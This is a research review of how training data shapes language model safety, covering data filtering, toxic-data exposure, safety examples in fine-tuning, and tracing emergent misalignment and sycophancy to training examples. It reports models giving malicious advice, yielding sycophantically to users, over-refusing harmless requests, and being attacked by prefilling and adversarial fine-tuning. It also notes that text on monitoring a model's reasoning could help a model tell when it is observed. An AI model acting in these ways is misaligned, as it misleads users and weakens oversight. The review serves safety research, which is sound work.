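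The results after post-training further weaken the idea that models simply imitate the AIs they read about, because the model trained with misaligned-AI documents then made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. One explanation, which the toxicity experiments below support, is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it. But misaligned-AI documents added late in training did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so timing matters, and nobody has yet explained why.

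The filter removed nearly a tenth of the text, including neutral discussion of AI, so the filtered model's lower score (31% versus 45%) may not be due only to the removal of negative portrayals.

The benefit of good examples is much better supported, since 9% and 6% are far from the rate that guessing would produce. On the article questions, the model had read about two million tokens per question on similar situations, so it could have scored well by recalling what the AI did in them. Recall can't explain the result on the held-out questions, where misaligned choices fell by almost as much. However, both sets of questions came from the same generator, in the same format and on the same broad subject. The model may have learned to recognise the answer a safety researcher would approve of, which is easier than acting well over a long task with no list of options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge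 that their models are too weak for realistic tests of this kind. They also found that the added documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has a clearer purpose when the goal is to keep certain knowledge out of a model. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons still contains the knowledge, and attackers can often extract it with a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning. If the training data never covered the subject, there is much less for them to recover.

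*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes the main earlier test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025). In that study, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to weapons of mass destruction before pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model. An attacker can try to restore the missing ability by training the model further, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. The filtered model was about ten times as resistant to this as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

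A document filter has to keep or drop each document whole. Suppose a biography of 1,000 tokens includes 50 tokens about the subject's cancer treatment. A filter for medical knowledge must either let those 50 tokens through or throw away 950 harmless ones. Short passages can matter, because GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in a corpus of English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens:

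1. Train a small classifier to decide for each token whether it belongs to the unwanted subject.
2. Run it over the whole pretraining corpus.
3. During training, ignore the model's errors in predicting the flagged tokens, so that they don't contribute to any gradient. In a stricter version, called *removal*, also replace them with a placeholder so that the model never reads them.

The researchers chose medicine as the unwanted subject because the models they could train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, have no dangerous abilities to measure. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Using 521-million-parameter models, they tested filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, filtering individual tokens harmed predictions of biology papers less than filtering whole documents did.

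The researchers measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest filtered model, this was about 1/7,000 of its actual compute with token removal and 1/30 with document filtering. Both gaps widened with model size. The 7,000 figure is probably rough, because the trained models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the comparison seems to extrapolate the unfiltered models' curve to far less compute than the smallest of them used.

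The exam results don't depend on that extension. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. On health questions that members of the public might ask, such as one about a common symptom, a language model rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a weaker effect.

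The loss was also fairly lasting. Token filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading *unlearning* method, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. An attacker with enough medical text and compute could still teach the model the subject from scratch.

Filtering could make it harder to train a model to refuse, because the model may need to know something about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Earlier studies of toxic language found this problem, but Rathi and Radford found that in medicine, models trained with token filtering generalised better from refusal training than the unfiltered model. Refusing every medical question may be easier than telling an insult from a harmless joke, because medical questions tend to use distinctive words.

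### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested adding abusive text to training data instead of filtering it out. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They held the clean text at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs for each share.

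As expected, more 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic. The researchers then tried four methods of reducing toxicity. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Two others were supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. The last, *steering*, finds a direction in the model's internal states that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the states away from toxicity while the model writes.

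The table compares training data containing no 4chan text with training data containing 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
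| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

After every treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model trained without it. The difference was large for DPO and steering but small for supervised fine-tuning. The comparison under strong steering overstates the benefit, because strong steering also damaged the 4chan model much more than the clean one. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these similar losses, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more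 toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, 10% and 15% worked about equally well. Li, Chen and colleagues don't recommend a particular share for other models.

They explain the benefit by how models store concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as

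largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, features that were rare in training overlapped most with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added more examples of them. If toxicity shares its direction with some unrelated concept, steering away from one also disturbs the other. The Olmo models showed a small change in the expected direction. Simple classifiers reading the internal states could identify toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the model had trained on 25% 4chan.

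The experiment also tested attacks, using 200 harmful requests with added text optimised to make models comply. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the one trained with 10% 4chan data. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

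### Teaching a model to check itself

Filtering can also fail because a model can infer forbidden statements from permitted ones that contain the same fact. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Its rules allow a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure", because a patient may ask about side effects, but forbid the model from telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure. A model that learns the first can infer the second.

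In models with 135 million parameters, after the researchers removed all forbidden statements from the training data, attackers still got forbidden answers 31% of the time by writing the first words of the model's reply, and 43% of the time by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. Rewriting the forbidden statements as warnings was no better, and the two attacks succeeded 43% and 62% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

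Their alternative, *Safety Reflection Pretraining*, adds safety judgements to the pretraining text:

1. Split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, without breaking sentences where possible.
2. Use a small safety classifier to label each segment as safe or unsafe, with a category such as violence for the unsafe ones.
3. Insert the label after the segment. After an unsafe label, add a marker that ends the text, so that the model learns to stop there.
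4. Add labels to the fine-tuning conversations in the same way, including one for the user's request.

The finished model therefore pauses at regular intervals while answering to evaluate what it has written. In the artificial world, combining these evaluations with the first filter reduced the two attack rates to 8% and 2%, and accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%.

The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With labels in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, the model detected 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% when only the fine-tuning data had labels. The share of its warnings that were correct fell from 98% to 95%. After an attacker fine-tuned the model with labels in both stages on harmful conversations, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for both an ordinary model and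 one whose pretraining data had been filtered and rewritten.

These results depend on the provider controlling the model. The provider mixed about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's fine-tuning data and made the model start every answer with a safety judgement. Without these two measures, compliance rose from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from zero to about 21% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The method is therefore useful for models that customers can reach only through a company's servers, but it adds little protection against a determined attacker if anyone can download the model.

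### When removal helps and when exposure helps

Removal works best for bodies of knowledge that a model can't easily reconstruct from the remaining data, such as the details of medicine. It also suits models whose parameters are public, because attackers can quickly train away a refusal but need much more data to teach a missing subject. The main drawback is that the model also performs worse on neighbouring subjects, though token filtering reduces this effect. Removal works badly when harmless facts imply the harmful one, as in the artificial world of drugs, because a filter then has to remove useful knowledge too.

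Exposure works better than filtering for conduct, such as avoiding insults or turning down an opportunity to deceive. A model can insult people using ordinary words, so deleting insults from its training data doesn't remove the ability and may make the model worse at recognising them. Many of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which gives the model a reason to avoid the action and an example of an AI doing so. The filtered model had read little about such decisions.

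Exposing a model to bad examples also requires something that teaches it how to treat them. Li, Chen and colleagues' models trained with 4chan text were more toxic until a later treatment suppressed the toxicity, so adding such text would be a mistake for a developer who plans to release the model without that kind of treatment. Developers can also combine the two policies. Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples of AI behaviour but removing, for instance, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when it is being observed.

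All these experiments used models far smaller than current commercial ones. Filtering medical text became more effective as models grew, and reflection remained effective up to 4 billion parameters. Nobody has shown how the effects of toxic text or of aligned-AI documents change with model size.

### The share of safety examples in fine-tuning

People often take a model that someone else developed and fine-tune it for their own task. This can weaken the model's safety even when the data looks harmless. A common remedy is to mix in *safety examples*, which are usually harmful requests paired with refusals. Several studies have measured how many are needed.

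*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) kept the total number of training examples fixed and replaced up to 30% of them with safety examples. Developers rarely publish their original safety data, so the researchers had each model write its own harmful requests and answer them. A second model then checked the answers, and the researchers replaced the unsafe ones with safe ones.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 10.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems alone, the rate was 22.9%. With 10% safety examples in the fine-tuning data it fell to 0.9%, but with 30% it was 8.1%. With a harder mathematics dataset for fine-tuning, the rate rose from 0.6% with 10% safety examples to 4.5% with 30%. Going from 10% to 30% therefore made the model less safe, but 30% still appears to be much better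 than none.

Fang and colleagues suggest that too many added examples make the model worse at recognising what is unsafe, but they didn't test this. Another possible cause is that the kind of example changed along with the share. The researchers tried to draw half of the safety examples from requests that the model had first answered unsafely. Fewer than 10% of the generated examples met this condition, so such examples may have run short at higher shares. These examples were especially valuable. Averaged over five tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 0.6% of the time when the researchers corrected the unsafe responses, and 5.0% when they deleted those examples. This matches the earlier result that rewriting influential examples worked better than deleting them.

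#### Which examples matters more than how many

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples per experiment. They compared two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers, averaged over seven fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | Task data only | 1% BeaverTails, random | 1% BeaverTails, selected | 1% Aegis, random | 1% Aegis, selected |
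|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

About a hundred random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama 3's rate of harmful answers, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. Fang and colleagues saw the same contrast when safety examples made up 10% of the training data, with BeaverTails raising Llama 3's rate from 6% to 32%. Both teams blame noisy data for the increases, which suggests some of the supposed safety examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests.

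The "selected" columns use a score that measures how much an example could teach this particular model. The researchers first averaged the model's internal states for 100 refusals of harmful requests, and separately for 100 answers that complied. For a request with response d, and with h(d) the model's internal state at the end of it, they calculated

s(d) = cos(h(d), average refusal) − cos(h(d), average compliance)

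at each layer and averaged over the layers. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An example's score is s for the dataset's refusal minus s for the model's own answer to the same request. It is highest when the model would comply but the dataset refuses, and near zero when the model would already refuse.

The score resembles a marginal contribution, because an example that repeats what the model already does scores low. But it requires no retraining and, like a quality filter, it doesn't penalise near-copies.

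Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of safety data during fine-tuning on mathematics and found that its effect on safety depended on the dataset. More BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, although selecting examples reduced this damage. A small share of Aegis examples greatly improved safety, but larger shares sometimes worsened it again. Safety can therefore improve and then worsen as the share grows with at least two kinds of safety data, although the best share differs.

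#### Needless refusals

A model trained to refuse every request would give no harmful answers, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, how often a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that whatever improved safety in their experiments generally raised over-refusal too. A share of safety data chosen only to minimise harmful answers is therefore likely to be too high for users with ordinary requests.

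The relationship isn't always smooth. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model a separate round of safety fine-tuning, and varied the share of general instruction data in that round from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal didn't fall steadily as this share rose, and the curve bent at 40% to 50%. That implies far more safety data than the 10% that worked best for Fang and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Menezes and colleagues were teaching a model to refuse, while Fang and colleagues were trying to preserve refusals that their models had already learned.

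#### How safety examples are written

Giving the same apology to every harmful request is a poor safety example if the model will be trained further. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that models learned such a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as quickly as they learned an arbitrary unrelated sentence. The models also lost it easily during later fine-tuning on harmless data. Responses that explained why the particular request was harmful lasted longer.

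The improvement was limited. In one test, a Mistral 7B model trained on such explanations gave harmful answers to 10.5% of harmful requests at first, but to 70.1% after further fine-tuning. So even with better-written examples, later training still needs to include safety data.

### What developers report

Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers use basic filtering of pretraining data as a safety measure, citing reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. This filtering mostly targets broad categories of unwanted text and is less precise than the token-level method.

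Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose post-training data proportions can be examined. In the version of the data that Tice and colleagues used, about 7% of the conversations (150,000 of 2.15 million) and about 10% of the preference pairs (26,000 of 270,000) concerned safety. These shares are close to the 10% that worked well in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has published a test of whether they are the best ones for Olmo 3.

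Developers publish a model's behaviour more often than the data proportions that helped produce it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly available model with 501 billion parameters that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These percentages depend on the whole training procedure, including reinforcement learning, so another developer can't infer from them what share of safety data to use.

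## Tracing unwanted behaviour to individual examples

When a finished model misbehaves, developers would like to find the training examples responsible and remove or correct them. This is far more precise than changing the share of a whole domain, but it works only if some examples matter much more than others and an attribution method can identify them. Researchers have tested both conditions on models they deliberately fine-tuned on bad data and on the published post-training data of the Olmo models.

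### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an example of emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it by training on bad medical, legal, financial and career advice, while good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The same insecure code did little harm when users in the training conversations requested it for teaching.

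One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to write in the voice of many characters, or *personas*, some of them villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice could then strengthen a villainous persona instead of teaching a narrow habit. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into separate features. In four models, fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and "uncensored" personas, and weakened features for refusal and safety. Artificially strengthening a single persona feature made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

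### Which bad advice does the most harm

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, investigated whether all harmful examples contribute equally to unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, ten times each. A second language model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they matched human values, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning.

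To estimate each example's influence, the researchers needed a gradient for "giving misaligned answers". Each question had ten rated answers, and they weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the question's average rating. If the average is 4, answers rated 1 and 7 get weights of −3 and +3. Anything the answers share, such as being in English, then largely cancels out. The researchers used EK-FAC for the curvature correction.

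The filter-and-retrain test removed a fifth of the examples and trained 12 new models for each condition, using four random starting points and three orderings of the data. WildGuard, a published classifier that estimates how harmful a text is, provided another ranking of the examples.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
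| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores clearly reflected a real effect, but removing the most influential examples helped only a little because 4,720 pieces of bad advice remained. Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, apparently because they had been diluting the effect of the rest.

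Training on small subsets produced larger differences. The misalignment rate was up to 60% after training on the most influential 5% of the data (295 examples) and about 20% after training on the least influential 5%. A random 5% caused at least as much misalignment as the full dataset, so deleting 95% of this bad advice at random would not have made the model any safer.

The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately, misalignment generally rose from the lowest group to the highest. Part of this rise occurs because some examples have less effect on everything a model learns. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

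#### Harmful and influential examples

The classifier's weak results came from a dataset in which every example was harmful, so it had nothing to separate. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a dataset with equal amounts of good and bad advice. They measured accuracy with the AUC, here the probability that a random piece of bad advice scores higher than a random piece of good advice. WildGuard had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC had 0.917. Yet removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, because the bad examples EK-FAC picked were more damaging.

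Paulo and colleagues write that they have no convincing explanation for what makes an example damaging. One of the ten most influential examples is advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, while one of the ten least influential is advice to an engineer with 14 years of experience to take a beginners' course. A language model's ratings confirmed that influential examples tend to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing examples by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

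#### Transfer between models

The researchers also tested ten Qwen and Llama models. In every one, removing the most influential fifth of examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, but the most influential examples differed between models. On car advice, most correlations between different models' rankings were 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and educational advice, some were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

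Filtering Olmo 3's training data with another model's scores still helped, though usually less than using Olmo 3's own scores. Models from the same family weren't clearly better substitutes than models from other families. A published list of dangerous examples would therefore be only a rough guide for a developer training a different model.

The link between narrow data and broad behaviour also varies between models. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared gradients of insecure and secure code with gradients of harmful answers about unrelated subjects. In a Mistral model, insecure code was more similar to the harmful answers than secure code was, with an AUC of 0.865. In a Qwen model, the AUC was 0.604, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

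### Individual words

An example contains many tokens, and some of them may matter much more than others. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored the tokens in 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised their probability:

score = log(probability after fine-tuning) − log(probability before)

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores log 4, or about 1.4. In a Llama model, the top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. Words that express certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were unusually common among the highest-scoring tokens, while medical terms were rare. This fits the link between overconfidence and influence in the career advice. In a Qwen model, however, the pattern mostly disappeared in comparisons between tokens that were equally hard to predict.

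They then fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same text but ignored the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The misalignment rate was 0.4% instead of 8.6% for Llama and 0.1% instead of 4.5% for Qwen. Ignoring a random 40% of tokens didn't help, with rates of 8.0% for Llama and 6.4% for Qwen.

The experiment doesn't show that a few confident words cause emergent misalignment. High-scoring tokens tend to be the ones the model found hardest to predict, so ignoring them removes much more of the training signal than ignoring the same number of random tokens. The top 10% accounted for half of the total score. The treated model may therefore have stayed aligned partly because it learned less from the data. Its perplexity on unseen bad advice was about twice as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. But perplexity rose much less on medical terms than on expressions of certainty, so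 the model did learn some of the content. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and there was one training run per condition.

### Back to pretraining documents

If fine-tuning strengthens personas that already exist, the documents that created them must be in the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues looked for such documents by measuring how strongly a million web pages activated each persona feature. They took the pages from Olmo 3's training corpus because the developers of the four models haven't published theirs. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

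The researchers then fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples based on these pages. When the responses were lightly cleaned human-written text, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages, the rate reached 10.4%, and less than 10% of answers were incoherent. Synthetic examples inspired by random pages gave a rate of 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate.

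So the subject matter contributes, but it has a clear effect only when a language model has turned it into a conversation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the conversational format from the effect of machine-written phrasing. It also can't establish that these pages created the personas, because a page can activate a feature without having helped to form it. Testing whether they did would require pretraining a model without these pages.

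### Attribution from internal states

Influence functions usually start from the gradient of one particular answer, so they may favour training examples that share its wording instead of its harmful character. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction v in the model's internal states that represents a trait, such as malice. With a(x) the internal state for a test text x, and H the Hessian of the training loss, the influence of training example z is

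[gradient of v·a(x)] · H⁻¹ · [gradient of the loss on z]

This takes about as much computation as an ordinary influence function. If we leave out the curvature and make some further simplifications, only a comparison of internal states remains:

v · [a(training response) − a(the model's own response to the same prompt)]

The score is high if the training response shows more of the trait than the response the model would have written itself. *DataRx* uses the same idea to select safety examples. An even simpler version, the *vector filter*, drops the model's own response and uses only v · a(training response). For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the version with both responses and 1,170 seconds (excluding Hessian preparation) for Concept Influence.

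Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. Concept Influence reduced malicious behaviour the most on all four. The simpler methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, where the harm is not visible in the text.

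They also used the scores on real conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Training on all of them raised a model's malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model did equally well on a test of conversational ability. These differences are small, and some of the reduction may come from training on less data, since the malice score rose with the amount of data.

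### An audit of Olmo 2

The experiments above mostly started with data that researchers knew to be harmful. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead examined the 378,341 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI used for DPO on Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o rated them. Each pair used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and a random other response as the rejected one.

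Their method describes both changes in behaviour and training pairs as directions in the internal states of the model before DPO:

1. Choose a prompt to which the model responds differently before and after DPO. Feed both responses through the earlier model and average its internal states over each response. The new average minus the old one is the *behaviour vector*.
2. For each training pair, subtract the average internal state for the rejected response from that for the preferred one. This is the pair's vector, and it shows which way the pair pushes the model.
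3. Rank the pairs by the cosine between their vectors and the behaviour vector.

Suppose the internal state has only two entries and the behaviour vector is (−1, 1). A pair with vector (−2, 1) has a cosine of 0.95, so it pushes the model strongly towards the new behaviour. A pair with vector (1, 1) has a cosine of 0 and is irrelevant. If we swap the preferred and rejected responses in the first pair, its vector becomes (2, −1) and its cosine −0.95, so the pair pushes against the behaviour.

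The method can also reveal behaviours that nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the cosines between hundreds of user prompts and hundreds of training pairs, then grouped the prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group showed that the model had learned to print titles in bold, and another that it gave longer replies to short greetings. A third showed that, after DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they also contained an unrelated, harmless instruction. Many of the matching training pairs were mislabelled, with a response that complied with a harmful request marked as better than one that refused.

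#### Removing pairs and swapping labels

To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts that triggered it and used the average to rank all the training pairs. They then changed the top-ranked pairs and repeated DPO. They compared this method with LESS, which ranks by gradient similarity, and with a language model that rated how toxic each response was. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful responses to 120 test prompts. Without changes to the data, the rate was 7.6%.

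| Change to the data | Random | LESS | Language-model judge | Behaviour vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Remove 12,000 pairs | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Swap labels of 3,000 pairs | 7.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Swap labels of 12,000 pairs | 5.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Swap labels of 30,000 pairs | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

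Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the behaviour vector, or 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping them reduced harmful responses by 78%. But the vector's advantage over other methods depends on the number of pairs. LESS and the judge both did better than the vector with 3,000 pairs removed, and LESS did much better with 12,000 swapped. The published confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. Removing random pairs gave results between 6.7% and 8.2%, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

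Removing pairs hardly affected the model's other abilities. After 30,000 labels were swapped, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to about 68%, and the model refused more harmless requests. Swapping labels on random pairs lowered mathematics accuracy by the same amount, so the drop seems to come from the number of labels swapped, not the choice of pairs.

Of the 20 models that wrote responses, four were clearly overrepresented among the preferred responses in the top-ranked pairs. Removing every pair from the four models identified by a variant of the ranking reduced harmful responses by 85%, to 1.2%, the best result in the study.

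#### What the audit costs

| Method | H100 processor hours | Cost of ranking all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour vector | 12 | $30 |
| LESS | 128 | $320 |
| Language-model judge | – | $500 |

These figures exclude the search for prompts that trigger the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidate prompts. Two versions of the model answered each prompt 100 times with the additional instruction and 100 times without it, and another model rated the resulting 3.2 million responses. LESS used the same 150 prompts and would need the same search, but the judge would not. The figures also exclude retraining, which is necessary to confirm the ranking.

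Gradient methods may not always need so much more compute. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients only for the network's last four blocks of layers, which let them process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100s. However, the two compute figures come from different models and data.

### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

The same approach failed on another unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of its models could answer, and 11 objections of varying force. Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

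The preference data contained little sign of the most obvious source of sycophancy, conversations in which the assistant gives in to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs had more than one turn. Of these, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of the 11 showed sycophantic agreement. Preferred responses also didn't agree with users more often than rejected ones did. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred one just 11% of the time.

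Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with a behaviour vector and removed up to 60,000 of them, which barely changed the sycophancy rate. This result alone is weak evidence, because a poor ranking could also have produced it. They took the internal states for the new responses from the model after DPO, a variant of the method that Xiao and Aranguri had tried and found inferior.

#### The difference between two models

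Other experiments give a better explanation. In almost half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In the sycophancy test, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6% of the time. DPO trains a model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one, so the model learns how the two writers differ on average, even if no single pair shows the difference clearly.

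To test this, Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with 15 pairs of models and repeated DPO with each. They compared the trained model's sycophancy with

log(sycophancy rate of the preferred writer / sycophancy rate of the rejected writer)

The rank correlation was 0.83, and a linear fit on the logarithm explained 76% of the variation. With the original Qwen pair, the trained model gave in 35% of the time according to the main text, or 38% according to the detailed results. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, DPO lowered the rate from 12% to 0.6%.

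Reversing all the labels isn't a practical remedy, because it also teaches the model to write like the weaker model. Accuracy on the full set of exam questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to answer within the length limit.

The ratio of sycophancy rates also can't be the whole explanation. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so the ratio is partly a measure of size. Two pairs in the detailed results help to separate these factors:

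| Preferred writer (its sycophancy rate) | Rejected writer (its sycophancy rate) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B (46%) | Olmo 2 32B (27%) | 18% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27%) | Olmo 2 7B (46%) | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B (5%) | Qwen3-4B (7%) | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B (7%) | Qwen3-14B (5%) | 7% |

With the Olmo 2 models, preferring the smaller but more sycophantic writer raised sycophancy. With the Qwen models, preferring the larger writer raised it a lot, even though that writer was slightly less sycophantic. Something else that comes with size or capability therefore seems to contribute, at least within the Qwen family.

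The effect also appeared in Tülu 3, another open model, when the researchers kept its DPO prompts but replaced the responses with those of the two Qwen models. Its sycophancy rate rose from 11% before DPO to 27% after it, whereas its original DPO stage, which used responses from many models, had made it slightly less sycophantic. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected responses made Olmo 3 at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Training it only to imitate the preferred responses raised its sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

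### Concentrated and diffuse causes

The harmful compliance in Olmo 2 had a largely *concentrated* cause, a limited set of mislabelled pairs that auditors could find and correct. The cause of the sycophancy in Olmo 3 was *diffuse*, since any large enough sample of pairs from the same two writers produced it. The bad-advice experiments fall between these cases, because some examples had much more influence than others, but a few hundred random ones were enough for the full effect. So even when influence is unequal, deleting the top-ranked examples may not solve the problem.

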